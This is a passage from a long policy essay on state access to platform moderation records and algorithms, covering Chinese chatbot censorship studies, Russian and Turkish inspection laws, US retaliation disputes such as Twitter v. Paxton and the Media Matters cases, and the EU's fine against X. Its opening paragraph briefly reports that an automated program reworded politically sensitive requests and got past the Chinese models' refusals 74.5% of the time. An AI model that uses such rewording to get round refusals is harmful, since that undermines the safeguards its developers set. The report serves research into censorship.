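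The restrictions were also fairly easy to get round. In a separate test on requests related to authoritarian politics, an automated program reworded those that the Chinese models had refused in English and obtained the content 74.5% of the time. The strictest models were not the hardest to get round. Most users won't go to that much trouble, so the refusals can still limit what the public learns, though they do little to stop a determined activist.

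### Why the cause is still uncertain

Pan and Xu measured how often models would answer questions about Chinese politics. They put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five foreign ones from 2023 and 2025, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the foreign models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

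The obvious explanation is that companies are obeying the rules, but a model could also pick up these habits from Chinese text that censors have already filtered. Filtered text does not seem to be the whole explanation, because asking in English should then have removed most of the difference, and the models' answers varied much less between languages than between Chinese and foreign developers. Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese models were less capable or designed for different customers. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against both ideas as a full explanation.

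The timing also suggests that regulation may have contributed to the censorship. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. But its academic origins might explain its openness just as well, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

Liu and colleagues gave the same model the same request with different place names, so general caution can't explain the China effect. Their experiment doesn't show how the model came to treat China differently. The difference could have come from the training text, safety training on related subjects, or a deliberate decision by the company. Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The gap in refusals was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but it disappeared when they left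 out two of the American models.

A further complication is that the American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none about anywhere else, which is unlikely to be because of the CAC's tests. They might have learned the association from their training data, or they might have refused because a user could go to prison for organising a protest.

The lawyers' accounts are better evidence of cause than either set of refusal rates, because they describe officials rejecting a model's answers and companies retraining it in response. Comparing the model before and after retraining would show what the inspection changed. The companies presumably have both versions, but no outsider has been able to compare them.

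### Inspection powers in Russia and Turkey

Russia and Turkey have also given their regulators a right to look at platforms' algorithms. Under Russia's 2023 law on recommendation technologies, services that choose content according to users' preferences must tell users that they do so and publish the rules they follow. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, can demand documents and access to the systems that produce the recommendations. It can also have a service blocked for not correcting a violation. It doesn't need a court's approval for either step.

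Amendments Turkey passed in October 2022 let its communications regulator, the BTK, order large social networks, without a judge's approval, to explain their algorithms and data processing. Companies have up to three months to answer. The authorities do need a court order to slow down a network that ignores certain demands. The same amendments made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to spread false information about matters such as national security or public health in order to cause fear.

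On paper, Roskomnadzor's access to working systems goes further than what Chinese companies file about their recommendation algorithms. But a legal power to inspect doesn't show that a regulator has used it or learned anything from it. Both governments can also pressure a platform by blocking it or making it too slow to use, which doesn't require understanding its algorithm.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. The 2023 law is unlikely to explain these refusals, because it concerns recommendations. Some refusals may have reflected a real lack of information, since models sometimes replied that they did not know the person.

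### How much control came from inspection?

On Chinese social media, threats seem to have mattered more than inspection. Weibo followed most of the orders it received before the algorithm registry existed, and game companies censored on their own initiative, using lists that regulators had not standardized. The state could also punish users directly. CPJ reports that a journalist who accused officials of corruption on Weibo spent a year in prison. Three people who joined a demonstration outside Southern Weekly's offices were sentenced to between two and a half and six years. Someone who knew about those sentences might decide not to write a protest post, and that decision would not appear in any moderation log.

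For chatbots, inspection and punishment are harder to separate, because a company must satisfy the inspectors before it can release its model. Officials would learn little more from the test accounts alone than from using the chatbot after its release. The accounts matter because the CAC can keep the model off the market until its answers change. If the CAC kept that power but stopped testing, companies would probably still censor, but with more guesswork about what to block. Testing lets officials correct companies that block too little or too much.

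Inspection could make the most difference where a company wants to resist. Sina's managers could tell their censors to go no further than Tencent because officials gave orders about news events but, as far as the documents show, did not review the instructions for each shift. A CAC official with the same access to Weibo that the minister had to the protest post's log could have found the softened orders within a day. The best measure of what inspection has added would be whether Weibo still disobeys one directive in six now that it has to file its algorithms, but finding that out would probably require another leak.

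## When does a demand for moderation records become pressure on speech?

An American official who ordered a platform to delete a lawful post would probably lose in court. Many U.S. disputes are therefore about an earlier step, an official demand for records of how a platform moderates. Such a demand can put pressure on the platform before anyone reads the records, because answering it costs money and exposes internal discussions.

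### Texas demands Twitter's records

Twitter permanently suspended President Donald Trump on 8 January 2021, two days after a mob of his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Google, Apple and Amazon then cut off Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, tweeted on 9 January that he would fight the companies "with all I've got". Four days later he sent civil investigative demands to Twitter, Facebook, Google, Apple and Amazon's web-hosting business. An official can issue these demands for documents without first asking a court.

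According to Twitter's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021), Paxton demanded all its moderation policies and procedures, including any that limited a post's reach. He also demanded every message about Parler since January 2019, though Twitter had taken no action against Parler. Twitter's lawyers pointed out that the demand covered even its rules on suicide and self-harm, while Paxton's press release had complained only of political bias. His office declined to narrow the demand.

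Twitter sued on 8 March. It argued that choosing which posts to carry is protected speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of articles, and that Paxton was punishing it for a choice he disliked. It added that disclosing its internal procedures would show people how to evade them. Paxton relied on a Texas law against deceptive trade practices. A company that tells users it moderates impartially but doesn't may be misleading them, and its internal records could show how it actually moderates.

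The courts never decided whether Paxton had retaliated. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Twitter v. Paxton* (2021) records that a federal court in California dismissed the case in May 2021, ruling that Twitter had to wait until Paxton tried to enforce the demand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in March 2022, reasoning that Twitter could ignore the demand without penalty until a Texas court ordered it to comply, and could raise its free-speech objections then.

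The Ninth Circuit's first opinion had also suggested that Twitter's statements about its fairness might count as misleading commercial speech, which would have supported Paxton's theory. In December 2022 the court refused to rehear the case but removed that passage. The digital-rights group EFF had urged a rehearing, arguing that a burdensome investigation can discourage speech even if the government never issues a clear order.

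### How an investigation can change a decision

EFF's argument exposes a gap in the earlier model of obedience, which weighed only the expected fine, *pF*, against *b*, the platform's gain from refusing. An investigation also has a cost, *k*, in lawyers' fees, staff time and lost confidentiality, which the company pays even if it wins. If the company expects an investigation only when it makes a decision the official dislikes, it gives in when

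k + pF > b

Suppose a platform would gain $2 million by keeping a politician suspended, but would then have to spend $3 million answering the attorney general's demand for records. It would reinstate him even if it had no chance of being fined.

A demand for records puts pressure on a platform's moderation decisions when the cost of complying depends on what the platform decides. If the attorney general sent every large platform the same demand each year, the platform would pay 3 million whether or not it suspended the politician, so the cost would give it no reason to prefer either choice. Even a cheaper demand can put pressure on a platform if it arrives only after decisions the attorney general dislikes.

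US courts decide much the same question in retaliation cases. A plaintiff must have engaged in protected speech, the official must have done something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and the speech must have caused the official to act.

### Two Supreme Court rulings on moderation and threats

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) strengthened Twitter's claim that moderation is speech. The Supreme Court was reviewing Florida and Texas laws that restrict how large platforms moderate, and it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they compile their main feeds under their own rules, and that a state may not interfere with those choices simply to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions.

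This protection may be weaker for some moderation models. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets it decide what is hateful. The majority also left open whether the protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that writes a detailed policy into a model's prompt could more easily show that people made the choices than one whose model had learned its own standard for what counts as hateful.

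*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned jawboning, or informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or carry speech. Maria Vullo regulated insurers for New York. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegation was true, she had violated the First Amendment.

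An official may criticise a speaker and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten them in order to suppress its views. To tell the difference, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company felt threatened. The NRA's victory was limited, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages.

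A demand for records is harder to classify than Vullo's alleged offer because a statute usually authorises such demands. An open investigation still gives an official something to bargain with. An attorney general could let a demand lapse after a platform reinstated a politician, without saying that the two were connected.

### The investigations of Media Matters

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. On 16 November 2023 Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors conservative misinformation, reported that X had shown companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts and that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. X sued Media Matters four days later. The same day Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, who had once promised to fight Twitter, announced an investigation of Media Matters under the consumer law he had used against Twitter. Missouri's attorney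 general, also a Republican, later issued his own demand to Media Matters.

Paxton had a legal theory here too. Texas law forbids disparaging a business with false statements of fact, and X accused Media Matters of manipulating data to produce the pairings of advertisements and posts. Paxton demanded records of Media Matters' funding, its reporting process and its communications with X's employees and advertisers. He also called the organisation "radical" and "anti-free speech", and encouraged other attorneys general to look into it.

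In May 2025, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a preliminary injunction against the demand. Edwards (2025) wrote the main opinion in the case, *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*. Paxton had not disputed that the investigation was retaliatory. He argued instead that the court had no authority over him and that the suit was premature, the point on which Twitter had lost. Media Matters provided sworn statements that its reporters were censoring themselves and that other journalists had become less willing to work with it. A federal court had also blocked Missouri's demand by late 2024.

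The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law nationally, sent Media Matters its own demand in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) describes a sixteen-page demand for twenty categories of information, including Media Matters' methods for evaluating news sources, its budgets, and the data and code needed to replicate its studies of advertising on social media. The FTC also asked for all documents about thirteen other organisations that track or rate websites for misinformation, hate speech or similar content. The demand did not include the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

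The trial judge blocked the demand in August 2025. *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (Chen and Moore, 2025) summarises her ruling that Media Matters was likely to show that the FTC would not have issued the demand without a retaliatory motive. The FTC replied that the suit was premature and that no evidence connected the article to the demand. In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the injunction, but it stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles".

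The case ended before the D.C. Circuit ruled on the appeal itself. Media Matters (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew its demand in a binding settlement and promised never to issue a substantially similar one. The group calls this a "complete and total victory", but the findings of retaliation remain preliminary.

The Media Matters cases show what can happen to outsiders who scrutinise platforms. Media Matters is not a platform itself, so the cases don't show how a company changes its moderation under investigation. Researchers should normally share the data and code behind a study, but when a government compels a critic to hand them over along with its correspondence and financial records, other critics may decide that similar studies are too risky.

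### A new route into court

A later dispute, this time involving a Democratic attorney general, has weakened the ruling against Twitter. New Jersey's Matthew Platkin investigated First Choice, a religious organisation that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. He suspected that such centres misled patients and donors, and he demanded donors' names, addresses and places of work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight*, this was one of several such investigations by Democratic state regulators. The centres say the officials targeted them for their religious views.

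King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court let First Choice sue over a demand before any court had enforced it. All nine justices agreed that the demand itself could do harm by deterring donors, but they did not decide whether it was unconstitutional.

Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AG's Subpoena Power Over Donor Information* suggests that the Supreme Court's decision may undercut the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Twitter's case. But the Supreme Court case concerned donor privacy, not moderation records, and a platform would still need evidence of present harm. Twitter did say it had to weigh the cost of an investigation whenever it considered acting against a user Paxton favoured, but an example of a decision it had changed for that reason would have been stronger evidence.

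Suing early lowers *k* but does not eliminate it. Media Matters needed almost a year to get rid of the FTC's demand, and in the meantime it had trouble keeping staff and did less research.

### The FTC's inquiry into "tech censorship"

The demand to Media Matters came during a broader campaign. In February 2025, the FTC asked the public for examples of platforms restricting users because of their opinions or affiliations. Responses were voluntary, and the comment period closed in May. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also interested in advertisers that boycotted platforms or publishers. In August he wrote to Google about reports that Gmail's spam filter, a scoring system much like a moderation model, blocked Republican senders more often than Democratic ones.

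These subjects can raise genuine legal questions. If competing advertisers agree not to advertise on a website, they may break competition law, and investigators would need their communications to prove it. A company that promises neutrality may have misled consumers if its filter treats the two political parties differently.

But before he became chairman, Ferguson had described his purpose in partisan terms, saying that the FTC should investigate because "progressives" who were "fighting disinformation" would not give up after losing the election. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, an advocate's account, presents the demand to Media Matters as part of that effort. FIRE and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) supported Media Matters in the appeal.

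NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, is suing the FTC over its investigation of the company and over conditions the agency attached to a merger of advertising firms. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a strongly opinionated account, traces the dispute to a conservative broadcaster's complaint about its rating. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and conditions had caused.

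The agency has continued to pursue speakers after losing in court. Masnick, Bode and colleagues report that it sued a transgender health non-profit in June 2026, a month after a federal court found its investigation of the group unconstitutional.

### Pressure to remove posts

Republicans have accused Democratic officials of the opposite, pressing platforms to remove more. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users argued that the Biden administration had coerced platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to sue, because they had not linked particular restrictions on their posts to pressure from particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had already begun to. The dissenting justices thought at least one user had shown the connection.

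That requirement is hard to meet without moderation records, as the users who challenged Israel's Cyber Unit had already found. Access to these records could therefore help users challenge a government as well as a platform.

The lawsuit continued on narrower grounds until the Trump administration settled it in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars three federal health and cybersecurity agencies from threatening to punish five named platforms for leaving up protected speech. It also bars threats meant to make a platform demote posts by "altering their algorithms". The agencies may still tell platforms that a post is wrong if they make no threat. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that the judge approved the settlement.

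The decree protects only posts by the plaintiffs, including Missouri and Louisiana when they post in an official capacity. If an agency violates the decree, the court can order it to withdraw its statement but can't impose a fine. The decree is also weak evidence of what Biden's officials did, because the administration that signed it already agreed with the plaintiffs' account, had given jobs to two former plaintiffs, and admitted nothing.

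Two related cases have also ended. The Justice Department (2026) settled a suit by the journalist Alex Berenson, who blamed federal pressure for his suspension from Twitter. In July, Masnick reports, the judge who handled the Missouri case dismissed a suit against disinformation researchers.

Republican officials have been accused of pressing for removals too, so the accusations don't divide neatly by party into demands to remove posts and demands to restore them. Masnick and colleagues report a 2026 ruling that Pam Bondi, then Trump's attorney general, violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms take down speech.

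### Can a reporting law control moderation?

If a law requires every platform to publish information about its moderation, officials can obtain that information without an investigation. The required reports might still influence moderation decisions, although such a law seems safer than an investigation because it applies whatever a platform has decided.

A 2022 California law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. American law lets a state require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products. The court found that these reports went beyond such facts because a company would have to describe its moderation in the state's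 terms, which would reveal its opinion of what counts as hate speech or misinformation. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

The judges suggested that California could have asked for less, for example by requiring a platform to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. Outsiders could then judge the decisions, and the platform would not have to adopt the state's vocabulary. Publishing the sample would also put posts back online that their authors or targets might prefer to keep offline.

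In *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022), the legal scholar Eric Goldman argues that even general reporting laws, through their enforcement, influence what platforms publish and give officials a way to punish editorial decisions they dislike. Suppose a platform reports that it removed 10,000 posts as hate speech, and an attorney general considers 4,000 of them legitimate political opinion. To decide whether the report was false, the state would have to review the platform's editorial judgments one by one. California's law allowed penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day, so a platform would have reason to adopt the attorney general's definition before any dispute began.

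Keller wants platforms to disclose more, even though she worries about turning moderation into a compliance function. In *Platform Transparency and the First Amendment* (2023), she accepts that state officials could abuse reporting laws like those of Texas and Florida. She wants courts to guard against this while leaving room for carefully written laws. The evidence from Meta is easier to reconcile with her position than with a rule that the state may never require disclosure. The public learned only through a leak that Instagram was hiding Palestinians' comments at a score of 25%, and under such a rule it would remain dependent on leaks.

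Goldman's objection is strongest where checking a report requires an opinion about speech. To verify a count of "misinformation", an official has to decide which posts qualify, but he can verify the value of a threshold, the date it changed or the number of government requests without judging any post. Restricting a reporting law to facts of the second kind would limit how much officials could use it to dispute editorial decisions, though an official who learns the threshold may still ask for a different one.

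### Signs that a demand is retaliatory

The four demands for records can be compared on the features that caused suspicion.

| Demand | Timing | Target | Internal material sought | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas to Twitter | 5 days after Trump's suspension | One of five companies, all of which had acted against Trump or Parler | Moderation procedures and messages about Parler | Two years of messages and every moderation rule |
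| Texas to Media Matters | Investigation announced 4 days after the article | A critic of X | Reporting process and contacts | Almost two years of records about Musk's purchase of X |
| FTC to Media Matters | 18 months after the article | A critic of X, with questions about 13 similar groups | Editorial methods and communications | Twenty categories, with no suspected violation named |
| New Jersey to First Choice | After a consumer alert about such organisations | An organisation opposed to abortion | Donors' identities | Many kinds of records |

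Timing alone is weak evidence. A conscientious regulator would also have questioned Meta within days of learning about the 25% threshold. A long delay doesn't clear an official either. The D.C. Circuit gave little weight to the 18 months before the FTC's demand, because Media Matters had faced lawsuits and other demands for nearly all of that time.

One-sided targets are stronger evidence of pressure on speech, especially when an official's choice of targets matches a political ally's interests. Paxton investigated Twitter after it suspended Trump, then investigated a critic of the platform after Musk bought it. But investigators often work from complaints, which may come mostly from one side. Evidence that the official ignored similar conduct by an ally would be stronger.

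A request for internal deliberations can be legitimate, since a company's private messages may be the only proof that it knowingly misled users. The request is more suspicious when ordinary records would be enough. An investigator checking whether a platform lowered its moderation threshold before a protest needs the history of its settings, not everything its employees said about the police. A broad request can also be innocent, because outsiders don't know which documents exist. Paxton's office refused to drop its request for Twitter's rules on suicide. That refusal is better evidence of pressure than the original breadth of the demand, because by then the office knew what it was asking for.

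The most persuasive evidence in the Texas and FTC cases was the officials' own statements. Courts may therefore catch indiscreet officials more easily than careful ones. King & Spalding expects regulators to respond to the First Choice ruling by drafting demands more carefully and explaining more precisely why they need sensitive information. Better drafting could reduce the burden on recipients, but it could also make a retaliatory motive harder to prove.

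## What do Europe's disputes over platform access show?

American officials who want a platform's moderation records usually have to rely on a law written for another purpose, such as consumer protection. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets officials require any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to supply the data they need to check its compliance with the act. They must give reasons, but they don't have to suspect the platform of anything. If the protest post had appeared in Warsaw, a regulator could have asked when the threshold changed without first accusing the platform of deceiving anyone.

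The first fine under the DSA started a quarrel between Brussels and Washington. European officials call it a transparency law, while Republicans in Congress call it a censorship law, and each side can cite parts of its text.

### Who may see what

| Who looks | What they may see | What they need first | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors the platform hires (Article 37) | All relevant data and premises, and answers from staff | Independence from the platform, and expertise | The audit report, minus confidential parts |
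| The European Commission or a national regulator (Article 40) | Data needed to check compliance, and an explanation of how the algorithms work | A reasoned request | Nothing directly |
| Vetted researchers (Article 40) | Data needed to study "systemic risks" in the EU | A regulator's approval of the project | The results, free of charge |
| Commission inspectors (Article 69) | Offices, records, IT systems and algorithms | A written authorisation or formal decision stating the purpose | Nothing, unless a published decision follows |
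| Commission staff monitoring compliance (Article 72) | Databases and algorithms, with explanations | An order to the platform | Nothing, unless a published decision follows |

The annual audit is meant to avoid the weakness of Facebook's outside audits in the 2010s, when the auditor relied on policies the company had already published. Auditors may not accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A platform that gets anything less than "positive" has a month to say what it will do, and can reject a recommendation if it explains why. But the platform still pays the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the platform met its legal duties, not whether its rule about crowds at police buildings is a good one.

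Researchers apply through the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for X is Ireland. They must disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect personal data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. The systemic risks they may study include harm to freedom of expression as well as the spread of illegal content, so a researcher could investigate over-removal this way. Outsiders have had no interface for retrieving removed posts, but vetted researchers can at least ask for them.

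Inspectors can enter a platform's offices, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. Under Article 72, the Commission can also order access to a platform's "databases and algorithms" without a visit. That wording seems broad enough to include a moderation model's weights, so a public authority in Europe can probably already get the white-box access that interpretability requires.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for submitting false information or resisting an inspection, and can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine is 100 million euros and the maximum daily penalty is about 1.4 million euros.

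### The Commission's several roles

The Commission is the EU's executive, and its members are politicians whom national governments nominate. It proposed the DSA and writes the detailed rules on audits and data access. It investigates the largest platforms, decides whether they have broken the law and sets the fine. In Texas, Ken Paxton had to ask a court to enforce his demand for Twitter's records, whereas the Commission can impose a penalty itself, which the company then has to challenge.

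The law restrains the Commission, which must state the legal basis and purpose of any request for information. Before it fines a company, it must explain its preliminary findings, give the company at least 14 days to respond and offer access to the case file. It must also publish its decisions. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The safeguard that would matter most to the person who wrote the protest post is that officials may use the data they request only to check compliance with the DSA. An official who passed that person's name to the police minister would be breaking the law. But the clause restricting the use of investigation material covers requests for information, interviews and inspections, and doesn't mention Article 72, which refers only generally to monitoring compliance. The DSA's purposes are also broad. Platforms must assess "negative effects on civic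 discourse and electoral processes, and public security", and an official could argue that a call to gather outside police headquarters concerns both discourse and security. None of the access provisions requires officials to tell users that they have looked at their posts.

Judges also have a limited role before an inspection. If a platform resists and inspectors need the police, national law may require a judge's approval. The judge checks that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's own courts can decide that, and they might not rule until after the inspectors have read the records. Even if a court then rules for the platform and orders a fine repaid, officials will still know what they read, such as the thresholds the platform uses.

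The United Kingdom gives its powers to Ofcom, a regulator separate from the government. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can demand information, remotely watch a platform's algorithms operate in real time, and appoint an outside specialist to report on a company at the company's expense. Senior managers can be prosecuted over failures to supply information. Ministers can still direct Ofcom to change its draft codes of practice in exceptional cases. Ofcom's separation from the government protects better against a politician running an investigation, but the public is less able to check the regulator's work because the Act, as passed, gave researchers no right of access of their own.

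### The fine against X

The European Commission fined X 120 million euros on 5 December 2025. Its *La Commissione infligge ammende per un importo di 120 milioni di EUR* (2025) gives three grounds, none of which concerns what users may say.

One charge concerned the blue tick. Twitter had given it to accounts whose identity it had checked, but after Elon Musk bought the company, anyone could pay for one. The DSA forbids a platform to deceive users about whether it has verified accounts, though it doesn't require verification. Jackson and Szóka (2026), in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, think X could probably have avoided this charge by clearly telling everyone that the tick's meaning had changed.

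The Commission also found X's advertisement archive nearly unusable. Researchers had to know an advertiser's username before searching, so they could not search for every advertisement on a subject. According to Jackson and Szóka, the result files could take several minutes to download and repeated some entries up to 57 times, which made them too large for other software to open. The archive also omitted the content of advertisements and the names of those who had paid for them.

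The remaining ground concerned researchers' access to public posts. X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting posts automatically, and its application process unnecessarily obstructed those who asked permission. X sells much the same data, so it would be hard to argue that the posts were too sensitive to share.

One test of whether a remedy depends on viewpoint is whether it would be the same for a platform with the opposite politics. By that test the remedy for X was neutral, because a socialist owner who praised the Commission would still have had to explain the platform's ticks, repair its archive and give researchers access.

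A neutral remedy doesn't rule out bias in the Commission's choice of target. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the Republican majority's staff, calls the violations a pretext for punishing X's defence of free speech. The dates count against the simplest version of this charge, that the Commission was retaliating for Musk's endorsement of Donald Trump for president. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and set out its preliminary findings on all three grounds on 12 July 2024, the day before the endorsement. But Musk had already quarrelled with Brussels over moderation by then, so an older grudge is still possible. A comparison with how the Commission treated other platforms whose archives were just as bad would be better evidence.

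The same proceedings also covered illegal content and the manipulation of information, and the Commission said in December 2025 that it was still investigating both. A decision on these issues could require the Commission to judge how X handles particular kinds of posts, so any second fine might not be neutral in the way the first was.

The public first read the full decision when the US House Judiciary Committee, an opponent of the Commission, published it in January 2026. The committee had obtained the 183 pages by subpoena, according to *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, had asked for the document three weeks before it was published. The Commission said that it publishes every decision but must first remove confidential material. This justifies some delay, but for nearly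 two months outsiders could not check the reasoning behind a fine for insufficient transparency.

X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the tick and 90 working days to submit an action plan for the archive and researchers' access. The Commission accepted the action plan in July 2026. The DSA requires such a plan to include an independent audit of whether the company carried it out, so outsiders should eventually be able to learn whether the archive works.

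### What the United States is arguing

X and Musk have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, the first challenges to a DSA penalty to reach the court. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues chiefly from jurisdiction and corporate separateness, not from the censorship that Republicans in Congress have alleged.

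It argues that the Commission exceeded its jurisdiction by reaching American companies that are not present or operating in the EU. The DSA applies to any service offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based, so the argument looks weak for the social network itself. It is stronger for Musk personally and for his companies unrelated to X.

Corporate separateness is the principle that a company's debts and offences are generally its own and not its shareholders'. According to the Department, the Commission based the fine on the turnover of either X's parent company or "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk". The choice affects the maximum fine, which is 6% of turnover. The House Judiciary Committee says the 120 million euro fine was slightly below that maximum, which implies a turnover of a little over 2 billion. If the relevant unit had a turnover of 20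 billion, the maximum would be 1.2 billion. In the earlier model of obedience, this would multiply *F* by ten even though neither X's conduct nor what the Commission could see had changed.

The court could therefore annul the fine because the Commission addressed it to the wrong people, without ruling on whether the ticks were deceptive. It could also uphold the fine without settling whether the DSA threatens free speech. The Commission says it is ready to defend its decision, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it has a lot of evidence and that the judges are fully independent, according to AFP's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026).

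American officials have their own interests in the case. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*, note that this was the second time in three months that the Justice Department had defended a company of Musk's, after a case about gas turbines at a data centre. Jahangir and Hendrix report that two weeks after the fine, the US announced visa restrictions on four disinformation researchers and on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen enforcement of the DSA. These restrictions give Europeans who scrutinise American platforms a reason for caution much like the one Media Matters described in court.

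### France asks for the algorithm

The French case against X is criminal and doesn't depend on the DSA. Paris prosecutors began investigating in 2025 after complaints that X's algorithm was distorting political debate in France. The suspected offences, tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from it, come from France's laws against hacking.

In July 2025 X said that the French authorities had demanded its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all user posts. It refused, calling the investigation politically motivated, and objected to two experts who it said would analyse the material. One of them, the researcher David Chavalarias, had led a campaign to help people leave X.

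Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, after the investigation had widened. Jackson and Szóka connect the search to sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with X's chatbot, Grok. In May the case became a judicial investigation, led by an investigating magistrate. The magistrate must look for evidence of both guilt and innocence before deciding whether anyone should stand trial, so this step is not a finding of guilt.

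The demand for the algorithm fits the original complaint, since nobody can establish whether X rigged its recommendations without examining how it makes them. The demand for every post is harder to justify. If X showed one political camp's posts to strangers 33% of the time and another's 30%, investigators would have a good chance of detecting the difference with a random sample of about 3,800 posts from each camp. A sample would be much less useful for finding a network of fake accounts, because it would miss most of the connections between accounts. So prosecutors might have had a reason to ask for everything, but a complete record would also show them what every French user had said about the police.

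X's complaint about the experts also deserves to be taken seriously. An expert who has campaigned against a company can still analyse its code honestly, but a defendant would reasonably want someone else to check the work. The DSA wouldn't settle this, because it requires vetted researchers to be independent of commercial interests but not political ones, and a platform can't object to a researcher's opinions. The better protection is to let X's own experts repeat the analysis on the same data.

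It is still unclear whether the eventual remedy would depend on viewpoint. A court could punish someone for secretly altering the system and not have to decide which opinions the system should have recommended. But if the court had to define an undistorted feed, it would be deciding how much attention each side of French politics deserves.

### Breton's letters

Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Musk in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. As the House Judiciary Committee quotes the letter, he warned of "spillovers" into the EU and said the Commission would not hesitate to "make full use of" its "toolbox".

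He did not ask for records or order X to remove anything. The letter can be read as a reminder of X's duties in the EU if the broadcast led to illegal content there. But it arrived before the interview began, it concerned a single candidate, and he was responsible for an open investigation of X. A less stubborn platform might have limited the interview's audience to be safe.

The Commission distanced itself from the letter, saying Breton had sent it without approval. The interview went ahead. Breton resigned the following month in a dispute with the Commission's president, but the Committee mentions his resignation right after describing its own complaints to him.

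Breton had also written public letters in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel. He told X that it was spreading illegal content and disinformation in the EU, and gave it 24 hours to respond. He wrote to Meta on 11 October, and two days later Meta announced its temporary cut in thresholds. The surge in hateful comments would be enough to explain the cut, and nobody has shown that the letter had an effect. But the letter did encourage Meta to remove more. It put illegal content and disinformation, much of which is lawful, into one warning with a one-day deadline, and a company trying to satisfy such a letter quickly has little reason to worry about removing too much.

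These letters are the clearest European case of design supervision turning into influence over speech. Breton needed no inspection to write them, because he was reacting to what anyone could see on the platforms. His advantage was that he could open or extend an investigation. An American attorney general gets the same advantage from an unanswered demand for records.

### TikTok's feed

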